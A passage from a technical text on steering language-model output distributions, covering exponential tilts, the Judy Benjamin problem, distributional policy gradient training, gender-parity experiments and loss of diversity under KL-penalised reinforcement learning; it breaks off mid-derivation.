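When a feature takes more than two values, the match with the tilt holds only in the limit of large batches. Van Campenhout and Cover prove that if we condition a batch on its average feature value being μ, the distribution of a single item approaches the exponential tilt with that average. Their proof compares batches from the reference model with batches from the tilted distribution p, which have the probability

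p(x₁) … p(xₙ) = a(x₁) … a(xₙ) · exp(λ·(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ))) / M(λ)ⁿ.

In every accepted batch the features add up to nμ, so the extra factor, exp(λ·nμ)/M(λ)ⁿ, is the same for all of them. It therefore cancels when we condition, and the conditional distribution is the same whether the texts came from a or from p. But the expected feature average under p is μ, so a large batch from p will already have an average close to μ, and requiring it to equal μ exactly hardly affects any single text.

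The limit can be a good approximation even for small batches. The model from the previous section produces texts with politeness scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, each a third of the time. In batches of ten that average exactly 0.7, a given text has these scores with probabilities 14.5%, 30.9% and 54.5%. The tilt with the same average gives 15.4%, 29.2% and 55.4%.

Several results extend the theorem. Vasicek (1980) shows in *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers* that the frequencies in the batch as a whole also approach the closest distribution. Csiszár, Cover and Choi (1987) state a version for more general requirements on these frequencies in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning*. If there is a unique closest distribution and some regularity conditions hold, any fixed number of items from the batch behave in the limit like independent draws from that distribution. Van Campenhout and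 Cover also present a theorem by Lanford about averages that must lie in an interval, which implies that conditioning on "at least half women" gives the same limit as "exactly half" for a model that normally writes about women less than half the time.

Intervals also avoid a problem with exact averages. Van Campenhout and Cover mention a feature with the values 0, π and 5. If the required average is π, no batch that includes a 0 or a 5 can meet it, so every item in an accepted batch has the value π. Classifier scores with many decimals cause a similar problem, because a batch will almost never hit the target average exactly.

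The conditional limit theorem gives a reason to choose the exponential tilt over other ways of reaching an average. Conditioning a text preserves the relative probabilities of all texts that pass, and conditioning a batch does the same for all batches that meet the requirement. A developer who accepts conditioning for single texts has good reason to accept it for batches, and for large batches it leads to the tilt.

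Conditioning a batch is infeasible as a sampling method, though, because the probability that exactly 50 of 100 biographies from the reference model are about women is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰. The divergence of the conditioned batch from the reference model is the negative logarithm of this probability, 67 nats, or 0.67 nats per biography. With larger batches, the divergence per biography approaches 0.65 nats, the divergence of the tilt from the reference model.

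### Proportions within a group

Some requirements set a share within a group, such as "half of the biographies of scientists are of women". Minimising KL divergence under such a requirement has a side effect that philosophers have debated since van Fraassen (1981) described it in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*.

In his example, Judy Benjamin is a soldier in the Blue Army who gets lost during war games. The terrain is divided into Blue and Red territory, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. An officer then radios that he does not know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability that she is in the Headquarters area is 3/4. The problem is to determine what probability she should now assign to being in Blue territory.

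The closest distribution that meets the constraint puts the probability of Blue at about 0.533, though most people answer 1/2 because the message seems irrelevant to Blue. Van Fraassen joked that Judy seems to be thinking wishfully, because the more certain she is that she would be at the enemy's headquarters if she were in Red territory, the more likely she thinks it is that she is safe.

Splitting the divergence into two parts, as before, explains the shift. Let r be the new probability of Red. Changing the proportions within Red from 50:50 to 75:25 has a divergence of

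D = 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.131 nats,

but this counts only in proportion to r. The total to minimise is

r ln(r/0.5) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/0.5) + r·D.

Setting the derivative to zero gives r/(1 − r) = exp(−D) = 0.877, so r = 0.467. Making Red slightly less likely lowers the total because the distortion inside Red is weighted by Red's probability. For a group of any size, the optimal solution multiplies the group's odds by exp(−D). Any constraint that changes the proportions inside a group therefore makes the group less likely.

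Peter Williams, whose comments van Fraassen reports in a footnote, replied that the shift makes sense in the extreme case. If the officer says that the probability of Headquarters given Red is 1, Judy learns that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on that leaves three equally likely areas, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue is 2/3. A rule that always gives 1/2 contradicts conditioning in this case, and one that makes an exception here has to jump from 1/2 to 2/3.

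Grove and Halpern defend the answer 1/2 by conditioning in a larger space, where the message is a fact about what headquarters believes. Before the call, Judy considers many beliefs that headquarters could have about her location, and the message rules out those that do not fit. With a uniform distribution over these beliefs, the probability of Blue stays at 1/2. Grove and Halpern acknowledge that this result depends on assumptions the story does not settle, including which other messages headquarters might have sent.

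They also ask what Judy should think if she knows that a message of this form is coming. Minimising KL divergence raises the probability of Blue for any stated odds except 1:1, so it seems she should raise it before hearing anything. Ordinary conditioning cannot do this, because the average of the possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each message is, must equal the original probability. Grünwald and Halpern report Seidenfeld's result that no larger space makes conditioning agree with the minimum-divergence answer in this problem.

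*A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (Douven and Romeijn, 2009) argues that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem after all. In slides for a talk, Douven and Romeijn also object that the distance-minimising rules proposed for the problem all change the probability of Red, each to a different value, and that there are no principled grounds for choosing among them. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues instead that an intuitive approach to Judy's case supports the maximum-entropy answer. *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) tries to make sense of the lower probability of Red.

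### The same effect in a language model

In the biography model of Khalifa and colleagues, 1.5% of outputs are about people in science. Suppose 7.4% of these are about women, the same share as among all biographies. A developer then requires 50% of the science biographies to be about women and constrains nothing else.

Let φ be 0.5 for a biography of a female scientist, −0.5 for one of a male scientist and 0 for all others. The requirement is then a constraint on the average of φ, E_p[φ] = 0. Raising the share of women among scientists from 7.4% to 50% gives a divergence of D = 0.65 nats, which multiplies the odds that a biography is about a scientist by exp(−0.65) = 0.52. The share of biographies about scientists therefore falls from 1.5% to about 0.79%.

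| Per 10,000 biographies | Female scientists | Male scientists | All scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 11 | 139 | 150 |
| Closest distribution with half women | 40 | 40 | 79 |
| Half women, same number of scientists | 75 | 75 | 150 |

The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding. The closest distribution reaches parity largely by reducing the number of biographies of male scientists. It has 28 more biographies of women and about 99 fewer of men. A developer who checks only the required share will see exactly 50% and may not notice that biographies of scientists have become half as common overall.

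Conditioning a batch gives an intuitive reason for this. Batches in which half of the scientists are women are extremely rare, but an unusual split is more likely in a small group than in a large one, so the batches that pass the test tend to contain few scientists. This is compatible with Seidenfeld's result because conditioning a batch matches the minimum-divergence answer only in the limit of infinite batch size.

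The closest distribution has a KL divergence of 0.0072 nats and the one that keeps 150 scientists has 0.0097, a difference of only 0.0025. Scientists make up so little of the output that halving their number has little effect on a measure that averages over all texts.

Philosophers disagree about Judy's case because they disagree about what she learns from the message. A developer has no such uncertainty and can state whether the group's size should change. One remedy is to add a second constraint fixing the share of scientists at 1.5%. The two constraints together determine the shares of female scientists, male scientists and everyone else, so Jeffrey's rule applies and gives the last row of the table.

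Another remedy is to impose a separate constraint for each prompt. A chat model has its own distribution over responses to "Write a biography of a scientist", and the developer can require half of those responses to be about women. The quantity to minimise is then

Σ w(c) · KL(p(·|c) ‖ a(·|c)),

where c is a prompt and w(c) is how often users send it. In the earlier calculation, the model could reduce the total by making the group rarer. Here the weights w(c) depend on the users, so no choice of p can change them. The minimum for each prompt is independent of the others, with a cost of 0.65 nats for the prompt about scientists and zero for prompts without a constraint. However, one model then has to learn to meet many constraints at once, which makes training harder.

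Khalifa and colleagues avoid the problem in some of their experiments by requiring half of the outputs to be about women and all of them to be about one profession, so the group of outputs about that profession cannot shrink.

The effect can return within a single prompt if the constraint covers only some of the responses. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a medical question name a drug, and 90% of those give the correct dose. Requiring 99% correct doses among the answers that name a drug lowers their share of all answers from 30% to 28.5%. The drop is small because raising accuracy from 90% to 99% within this group requires a divergence of only 0.07 nats from its original distribution. The developer may welcome more cautious answers, but should know that the constraint produces them.

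The table lists the approach that fits each kind of requirement.

| Requirement | Example | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Every output passes a test | No output is toxic | Conditioning, which is also the maximum-entropy solution |
| Every output reaches a minimum score | Politeness of at least 0.5 in every reply | Conditioning on the threshold |
| The average score reaches a value | Average politeness of 0.7 | Exponential tilt |
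| Groups that do not overlap have given shares | Half of the biographies are of women | Exponential tilt, which is the same as Jeffrey's rule |
| A share within a group changes, but the group's size does not | Half of the scientists are women | Tilt with a second constraint on the group's size, or a separate constraint for each prompt |

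## Training a model to match the target distribution

Generating text from the target p one token at a time requires the probability of each next token under p. That probability depends on how likely each possible continuation is to meet the constraints, and there are too many continuations to sum over. Developers therefore train a second model π, which starts as a copy of the reference model, until its distribution is close to p.

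### The distributional policy gradient

Here "close" means a small forward KL, which splits into two sums:

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log π(x)

Only the second sum depends on π, so the task is to maximise the average log-probability that π gives to texts from p. Developers do the same when they train a language model on a collection of text, but here no collection of texts from p exists.

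*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) introduced a method that gets around this, the distributional policy gradient. It draws texts from some other distribution q, the proposal, and corrects for the difference with importance weights. If ∇ log π(x) is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make x more probable, then

E_p[∇ log π(x)] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · ∇ log π(x)].

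This holds for any q that can produce every text that p can. The formula still contains p's normalising constant Z, which may be unknown. Without that constant, the target is P(x) = a(x)b(x) for conditioning and P(x) = a(x)exp(λ·φ(x)) for a tilt, and Z is the sum of P(x) over all texts. Replacing p with P multiplies every step by Z, which a change in the learning rate can offset.

Training then repeats four steps:

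1. Draw a text x from the proposal q, which at the start is the reference model.
2. Compute the weight P(x)/q(x).
3. Move the parameters of π in the direction ∇ log π(x), by an amount proportional to the weight.
4. After a batch of texts, estimate whether π is now closer to p than q is. If so, replace q with a copy of π.

In the first round, q = a, so the weight for a criterion is b(x) and the model trains only on the texts that pass. For the biographies, where λ = 2.53 should raise the share of women from 7.4% to 50%, each biography of a woman has weight 12.5 and the others have weight 1.

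A model with a single parameter shows why this leads to the right share. Let the parameter be the log-odds of writing about a woman, and let s be the model's current share of women. A biography of a woman moves the parameter by 1 − s times its weight, and any other biography moves it by −s times its weight. The average movement is

0.074 · 12.5 · (1 − s) − 0.926 · 1 · s = 0.926 · (1 − 2s),

which is positive while s is below 0.5 and zero at exactly 0.5.

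Replacing the proposal matters most for rare features. GPT-2 needs about 12,500 draws to produce one text with the word "Wikileaks", and until it does, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Once π uses the word in 1% of its texts, a proposal copied from π produces an example about every 100 draws. Khalifa and colleagues tested three words of different rarity ("Vampire", "Paris" and "US") and found that training converged faster with a changing proposal than with a fixed one.

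The test in step 4 requires the distance from p, which nobody can sample. The 2019 method used held-out texts for the comparison, but a developer who starts from constraints has none. Khalifa and colleagues therefore estimate the distance from the same draws:

KL(p‖π) = −log Z + (1/Z) · E_q[(P(x)/q(x)) · log(P(x)/π(x))]

They estimate Z as the average weight, and keep a running average throughout training so that the estimate improves as samples accumulate.

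### Reducing the noise in the updates

A model that already matches the target still receives updates. If π and q both equal p, every text has the weight Z, which is 1.85 for the biographies. In the one-parameter model, each biography of a woman then pushes the log-odds up by 0.93, and each other biography pushes them down by the same amount. These pushes cancel on average, but a batch of 64 can easily contain 36 women and 28 others, and the model then drifts away from the target by chance.

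Reinforcement learning has the same problem and a standard remedy, which is to subtract a baseline, typically the average reward, from each reward. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022) brought this idea over in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models with no Catastrophic Forgetting*. When π itself is the proposal, the average weight is Z, so the update becomes

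(P(x)/π(x) − Z) · ∇ log π(x).

The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged because ∇ log π(x) averages to zero over texts sampled from π. This is because π(x)∇ log π(x) = ∇π(x) and the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. If the proposal q is a different model, the term to subtract is Z·π(x)/q(x).

With the baseline, every individual update is zero once π equals p. The baseline helps less early in training. In the one-parameter model it reduces the variance of the first updates by only about 30%, since most of that variance comes from whether a batch contains any biographies of women. It also gives a biography of a man the weight 1 − 1.85 = −0.85, so the update makes that text less probable. Without a baseline, every text in the batch becomes more probable to some degree, and only the relative sizes of the increases matter. Korbak and colleagues found that the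 baseline improved stability, sample efficiency and how well the models met the constraints on tasks that constrained topic, sentiment and the share of women.

### A separate target for each prompt

The method described so far trains a model that generates text without a prompt. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022), from the same group, extends it to models that translate, summarise or complete code. Each prompt c has its own target distribution p_c. In translation, for example, p_c could be the reference model's distribution over translations of one sentence, conditioned on the translation meeting a criterion. Training minimises the average of KL(p_c‖π(·|c)) over prompts.

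The learning rate can no longer absorb the normalising constant, because each prompt has a different one. Suppose half of the reference model's answers pass for one prompt and 1% pass for another. If the updates used P instead of p, the first prompt would count 50 times as much as the second, so the model would learn least from the prompts where it needs to change most. The method therefore draws several answers for each prompt, estimates that prompt's constant from their average weight, and divides by it. The estimate is rough when few answers pass, and if none do, the prompt contributes nothing to the batch.

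The group tested the method on the language models T5 and GPT-Neo, using criteria such as whether generated code compiles. The trained models met the criteria more often and, unlike those trained with the comparison methods, kept their other abilities.

### The first experiments with GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues tested their method on 17 pointwise constraints. Nine required the text to contain a particular word. The frequencies of these words in GPT-2's texts ranged from 7 in 1,000 ("US") to 6 in 100,000 ("amusing"). Four constraints required at least one word from a list on a topic such as politics or computers, and four required the text to receive a particular label from a classifier, such as "very negative" or "clickbait".

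They compared it with three reinforcement learning methods. The first maximised the feature alone. The second maximised P(x), the product of the reference model's probability and the criterion. The third, by Ziegler and colleagues, maximised the feature minus a penalty for diverging from GPT-2.

Maximising the feature alone quickly made nearly all outputs satisfy the constraint, but the model diverged very far from GPT-2. The outputs for "very positive" differed from each other but repeated phrases such as "high quality performance". Maximising P(x) led to the single repeated sentence described earlier. Many texts satisfy the feature equally well, but usually only one of them has the highest P(x), so maximising P(x) favours producing only that text. The distributional policy gradient avoids this collapse by using P(x) as a weight instead of a reward.

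The method with the penalty met the constraints slightly more often than the distributional policy gradient did, but its training was much less stable. For the "very positive" constraint, two sentences made up 80% of its 10,000 sampled outputs. Averaged over the 17 tasks, the distributional policy gradient stayed closest to GPT-2, came closest to the target and had the most diverse outputs overall. Not all of its outputs met the constraints when training stopped after 30,000 steps, but the share that did was still rising.

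The biography experiments had no such comparison methods, because a reward for single texts cannot express what share of the texts must have a given property. The table gives the results for the biography model.

| Constraints | Feature | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
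| | Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Women, all in sports | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 31.9% |
| | Sports | 17.5% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Women, all in art | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.6% |
| | Art | 11.4% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Women, all in business | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 37.7% |
| | Business | 10.1% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Women, all in science | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |

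(For the first experiment, the paper's text gives 35.6% instead of 36.7%.) A single method moved every share in the right direction and, in most cases, raised the share of women about fivefold. But no model came near 50% women. The paper also claims that the mixed experiments raise each share by just the right amount, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

### Why the models missed their targets

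The target itself may explain part of the shortfall. The loose tolerance in the search for λ could have left the target at 40% women instead of 50%. If that happened in the first experiment, the trained model was only about three percentage points away from its target.

The same tolerance can explain at most ten points of the shortfall in science biographies, sampling error aside. The target therefore had at least 30% science biographies, but the model reached 20.1%, and the rest of the gap comes from training.

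Rarity is the most likely cause of the shortfall. In the four mixed experiments, the rarer the profession was at the start, the further the trained model stayed from 100%. About 1 in 80 of the first proposals was about science, and if women are as common among scientists as in the biographies overall, only about 9 in 10,000 were about a female scientist. The weights meant to teach the model the new distribution were based on these few texts.

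The forward KL also penalizes the remaining violations only weakly as the model approaches the target. If a model gives sports biographies the right relative probabilities but writes about something else 7.1% of the time, its forward KL is −ln(0.929), or 0.07 nats. For a similar model that should write only about science but does so 74.7% of the time, it is still only 0.29 nats. The method therefore does not reliably enforce a strict prohibition, and a developer who needs one has to filter the trained model's outputs, for instance by rejection sampling.

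### Two newer losses

Smith and colleagues propose two other ways to train π towards the closest distribution. Both draw samples from the current model, so they need no separate proposal, and both work with any feature that a program can compute.

Their relax loss skips the estimation of λ. It penalises the squared error in the averages directly and adds the divergence from the reference model:

(E_π[φ] − μ)² + γ · KL(π‖a)

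With several features, the loss sums their squared errors. The number γ sets the weight of closeness relative to accuracy. The distribution that minimizes this loss is again an exponential tilt, with λ = 2(μ − E_π[φ])/γ, which follows from setting the derivative to zero as in the earlier derivation. Because λ is non-zero only if some error remains, minimizing the relax loss never quite reaches the target. For the biographies, γ = 0.1 would give 39.5% women, γ = 0.01 would give 48.8% and γ = 0.001 would give 49.9%. Smith and colleagues prove in general that the error shrinks in proportion to γ.

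Sampling noise inflates the squared error measured on a batch. If a model writes about women exactly half the time, the share of women in a batch of 64 biographies typically differs from 50% by about six points, so the squared error averages 0.004 when it should be zero. The method subtracts an estimate of this sampling variance so that the model isn't penalised for chance variation.

The reward loss first estimates λ from samples of the reference model and then minimises the reverse KL between π and the resulting tilt:

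KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖a) − E_π[λ·φ(x)] + constant

Minimizing the reward loss is reinforcement learning with the reward λ·φ(x) and a KL penalty. Khalifa and colleagues target the same tilted distribution but minimize the forward KL. The reward loss has no γ to tune, so Smith and colleagues recommend trying it first when computing time is limited, then trying the relax loss with a range of γ values if the results are poor.

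### Gender and profession in children's stories

The main language experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open nine-billion-parameter model. It had to write stories for three-year-olds that begin "Once upon a time there was a" and then name a profession. The prompt was adapted from TinyStories, an earlier project on very simple stories. Only 18% of the lawyers in the model's stories about a lawyer were female, while women made up 41% of US attorneys in 2024. Smith and colleagues chose eight professions (doctor, lawyer, teacher, pilot, chef, scientist, nurse and artist) and required gender parity for each.

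The prompt already asked for male and female characters with roughly equal probability, which reduced the imbalance for some professions but left most of it in place overall. The researchers then trained one model on all eight prompts, with 64 stories per profession in each batch. Training took 200 steps, or six hours on one H100 graphics processor.

They ran the method of Khalifa and colleagues with the same λ and batch size. At the same distance from the original model, the reward loss did slightly better than that method, and the difference was statistically significant. The relax loss left less than a third as much gender imbalance as that method but moved the model further from the original. The sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the trained and original models stayed below 1.7 nats per story. By this measure, an exact tilt to parity would need about 0.5 nats for a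 profession that starts at 18% women and about 1.7 for one that starts at 2.5%, so the trained models did not move much further than the constraints required.

The feature in this experiment is 1 for a female character, −1 for a male one and 0 if a simple program cannot determine the gender, and the constraint is that the average is 0. Stories with no clear gender already score 0, so even the exact solution makes them more common. If 93% of a profession's stories had a man, 2% a woman and 5% neither, the closest distribution with an average of 0 would raise the share of unclear stories to 15%. The reported imbalance counts only stories with a clear gender, so it would not reflect this shift. A second constraint fixing the share of unclear stories would prevent it.

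A developer can't list every profession that users will ask about, so Smith and colleagues tested six professions not used in training: sheriff, judge, accountant, dancer, athlete and baker. The imbalance fell significantly for four and grew for two. Training on some prompts carries over to similar ones, but not reliably enough to assume parity without measuring it.

### Many constraints and rare features

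The relax loss does not need λ, so it can handle more constraints than the reward loss. In the simulation where estimating λ usually failed beyond 30 constraints, the relax loss still removed most of the error with 1,000, although its excess divergence from the original model grew with the number of constraints. It did better than the reward loss even when the reward loss used the correct λ, so poor estimates of λ only partly explain the reward loss's weaker results.

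The protein models gave a similar result. The relax loss handled all 99 constraints and brought one model's structures nearly five times closer to those of natural proteins, while the reward loss, limited to 15 constraints, brought them twice as close.

Training a model to match target averages can still make individual outputs worse. Smith and colleagues also trained an image model to show six wild animals equally often. The relax loss reduced the distance from equal shares by two thirds, but about 8% of the images then showed none of the six animals, often showing a dog or a cat instead, and others blended several species. These errors come from the training, since an exact tilt would leave the distribution of images within each group unchanged. A developer who checked only the shares of the six animals would miss the blends.

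The clearest evidence on rare features comes from a simple model that generates numbers in two clusters. Training used batches of 100 and aimed to halve the rarer cluster's share. Both losses removed 80–90% of the error when that share started at 1%, about half when it started at 0.1%, and less below that. At 0.1%, nine out of ten batches contain no example from the rarer cluster. Larger batches might make the losses effective for rarer features, as Smith and colleagues suspect.

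Making a rare output common was easier than suppressing an output. Both losses raised an output's share from 0.1% to 80% with high accuracy. This is probably because each successful step toward a more common output puts more examples of it in the next batch, whereas each successful step in suppressing an output leaves fewer.

### Repeated requests

Chat models usually answer a request without access to their answers to other users. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the distribution of answers. They asked four models about 39 occupations in the United States and the United Kingdom, 100 times each with different wordings, and recorded the gender, race or sentiment in the answers. For gender, one target was the real share in each occupation, such as 96% men in US construction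 work, and another was an even split. For race and sentiment, the target was an even split.

The measure is the mean absolute error between the observed and required shares. With two genders, an error of 0.3 means that a model that should have produced 50% women produced 20% or 80%. The table shows the average over six settings.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
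|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.267 | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.280 |
| Prompt that states the required shares | 0.311 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.319 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.333 | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| Fine-tuning on examples in the right shares | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| Steering tokens | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.103 |

Stating the required shares in the prompt increased the average error for all four models. A vaguer request to follow real-world statistics did worse than no request in every setting tested. A model has no access to its other answers, so it cannot correct the balance and has to produce each answer at random with the right probabilities. These are small models from 2024, so larger and newer ones may do better.

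Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. In all eight tests where the target was an even gender split, its error was 0.500, the largest possible, which means that every answer about a given occupation had the same gender. The loss compares individual answers and has no term for the overall share of each kind of answer, so it does not counteract this collapse.

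Jiang and colleagues add a steering token to the model's vocabulary for each attribute, such as one for "male" and one for "female". The model first draws one of these tokens and then writes an answer to match. One part of the loss is the KL divergence between the required shares of the attributes and the probabilities of their steering tokens. Another part trains the model to write text that fits the token.

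This closely resembles the coin flip that implements Jeffrey's rule, which first draws a group and then a text from that group. It turns a constraint on whole texts into a constraint on a single next token. A developer can read and adjust that token's probabilities directly, so training doesn't depend on finding rare texts. For UK occupations with an even gender split, the error of the two Qwen models fell to 0.046 and 0.048. With 100 answers, a perfect model would have an error of about 0.04 by chance.

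The advantage over plain fine-tuning is less consistent. Training on a synthetic dataset with the right mix of answers achieved most of the improvement by itself, and one of the simpler methods beat the steering tokens in 6 of the 24 combinations of model and setting. The test requests were also new wordings about occupations seen in training, which is an easier test than the held-out professions that Smith and colleagues used.

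The exponential tilt stays as close to the reference model as the constraints allow, but steering tokens are not trained to do this. The answers within each group come from what the model learned from the synthetic examples, so the stories about women may be less varied than before even if the share of women is right.

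## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and the loss of diversity

Developers commonly train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which of two texts people prefer, then train the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can replace the reward model, scoring correct answers 1 and all others 0. Both kinds of training tend to make outputs less varied. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the target distribution or how training approaches it.

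### Maximising reward alone

Let r(x) be the reward for text x. The average reward of a model π, E_π[r], cannot exceed the highest reward of any single text, and it equals that maximum only if every text the model produces earns the highest reward. If only one text does, the optimal model always writes it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it, because the collapsed model maximizes the average reward.

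With a verifier, many texts tie for the highest reward, and every distribution over correct texts is optimal. Training still tends to lose variety. Suppose the reference model, asked to prove a theorem, writes proof A 9% of the time and proof B 0.1% of the time, and the other 90.9% consists of many different failed attempts. In a simple model with one parameter per text, an average update raises the parameter of text x in proportion to

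π(x) · (r(x) − average reward).

This is 0.09 × 0.909 = 0.082 for proof A and 0.001 × 0.909 = 0.0009 for proof B. Both proofs are correct, but A gains 90 times as fast because the model writes it 90 times as often. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, the ratio of A to B has grown from 90 to about 89,000, and proof B has fallen from 1 in 1,000 texts to about 1 in 90,000.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-reward objective itself and argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse. It proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the model's current probability of that outcome. This cancels the advantage an outcome gets from being common, so outcomes with equal rewards end up equally frequent.

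### The optimum with a KL penalty

The usual objective subtracts a penalty, whose strength is the number β:

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖a)

Writing both terms as one sum gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / (a(x) exp(r(x)/β)) ).

The expression a(x) exp(r(x)/β) is an exponential tilt before normalisation. Let M be its sum over all texts and p_β(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / M the normalised tilt. Then

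J(π) = β log M − β · KL(π‖p_β).

Only the last term depends on π, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL between the model and p_β. The optimum over all distributions is therefore p_β itself. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves this result and notes that Ziegler and colleagues mentioned the optimum in 2019 without deriving it.

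The optimum is the maximum-entropy solution with the reward as its feature and λ = 1/β, so no other distribution with the same average reward is closer to the reference model. But the developer doesn't set the required average reward directly. The developer chooses β, which has no obvious meaning of its own, and β determines the average reward.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the optimum as Bayesian inference, which revises a prior distribution in the light of evidence. The reference model is the prior. Suppose that r(x) is the logarithm of the probability, according to a classifier, that x is inoffensive. Then exp(r(x)) is that probability, and Bayes' rule gives

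p(x | inoffensive) = a(x) exp(r(x)) / Σ a(x) exp(r(x)),

which is the optimum for β = 1. Rejection sampling would produce the same distribution if it accepted each text with probability exp(r(x)). Conditioning on a criterion is the special case where that probability is always 1 or 0. Any reward with an upper limit fits this scheme, because subtracting the limit from every reward makes them all zero or negative without changing the optimum.

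The training objective has a Bayesian meaning too. For β = 1, it is a lower bound on the log-probability that a text from the reference model is inoffensive:

log Σ a(x) exp(r(x)) ≥ E_π[r(x)] − KL(π‖a).

The gap between the two sides equals the reverse KL between π and the Bayesian posterior. Statisticians call maximising such a bound variational inference.

Other values of β fit the reading less well. Setting β = 0.1 is like requiring ten independent judgements to agree. A text that the classifier rates 0.99 would pass with probability 0.90, and one rated 0.9 would pass with probability 0.35. The evidence doesn't determine how many judgements to require, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that their view offers little guidance on such settings.

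They also use the reading to argue that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for language models. Reward maximisation degenerates without a KL penalty, whereas the distributional policy gradient works without maximising a reward, so they credit the success of penalised training to minimising a divergence. This argument is persuasive when a reward model judges style or tone. It is weaker when a verifier provides the reward, because developers now often set β to zero in that setting and still get large gains in accuracy, though they lose some variety.

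Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. A possible explanation is that exact tilts follow the same relationship when rewards are normally distributed, as the KL divergence of λ²/2 in the earlier example implies. Training would therefore follow it too if it passed through successive exact tilts, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

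### What happens as the penalty shrinks

With a verifier, the factor exp(r(x)/β) is exp(1/β) for correct texts and 1 for all others. As β falls, the incorrect texts lose their share, and the optimum approaches the conditioned distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues prove this and give the remaining distance. It equals the share of incorrect texts under p_β,

(1 − Z) exp(−1/β) / (Z + (1 − Z) exp(−1/β)),

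where Z is the acceptance rate of the reference model. For the theorem with two proofs, Z is 9.1%.

| β | Correct texts | Proof A | Proof B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 9.1% | 9.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 21.4% | 21.2% | 0.24% |
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 42.1% | 0.47% |
| 0.2 | 93.7% | 92.7% | 1.03% |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 98.9% | 1.10% |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 100% | 98.9% | 1.10% |

Criteria that few texts meet need a weaker KL penalty. For the requirement that a text contain the word "Wikileaks", which has an acceptance rate of 8 in 100,000, 36% of texts still lack the word at β = 0.1, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 at β = 0.05.

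As β falls, the optimum improves, but missing it lowers the objective by less. A model π scores β · KL(π‖p_β) below the maximum. A model that always writes proof A has a reverse KL of only −ln(0.989) = 0.011 nats. At β = 0.001, dropping proof B therefore lowers the objective by 0.00001 units of reward, about a hundredth of what the model loses by making one mistake in 1,000 texts. At β = 0, a model that repeats one correct text scores as well as the conditioned distribution.

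### Why reverse KL drops answers and forward KL keeps them

The reverse KL averages over the texts that the trained model writes, so a correct text that the model never writes adds nothing to the sum. The forward KL averages over texts from the target, so it is infinite if the model never writes proof B. The forward KL penalises mistakes only weakly, as in the biography experiments, while the reverse KL from the conditioned distribution is infinite if the model ever makes one.

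Both divergences are zero when the model matches the target exactly. The choice between them matters because real models cannot match it exactly and training stops early.

In 2023 Go and colleagues introduced f-DPG, which extends the distributional policy gradient from the forward KL to any f-divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues apply it to a family of divergences with one parameter, α, and call the result α-DPG. For α between 0 and 1 the divergence is

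D_α(π, p) = (1 − Σ π(x)^α · p(x)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)).

The divergence approaches the forward KL as α goes to 0 and the reverse KL as α goes to 1. The paper's example has three possible outputs, of which the first and third are correct. The target distribution gives each correct output a probability of 50%.

| Probabilities of the three outputs | Forward KL | α = 0.5 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
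| 33%, 34%, 33% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 34.1 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 10.3 |
| 1%, 10%, 89% | 1.67 | 1.05 | 10.6 |

The forward KL is lowest for the balanced model, even though it is wrong 34% of the time. At α = 0.99, the two models that are wrong 10% of the time have much lower values, and it hardly matters how unevenly they divide the rest. A formula that Kruszewski and colleagues derive explains the pattern. If s is the model's share of correct texts and π_s is its distribution among them, then

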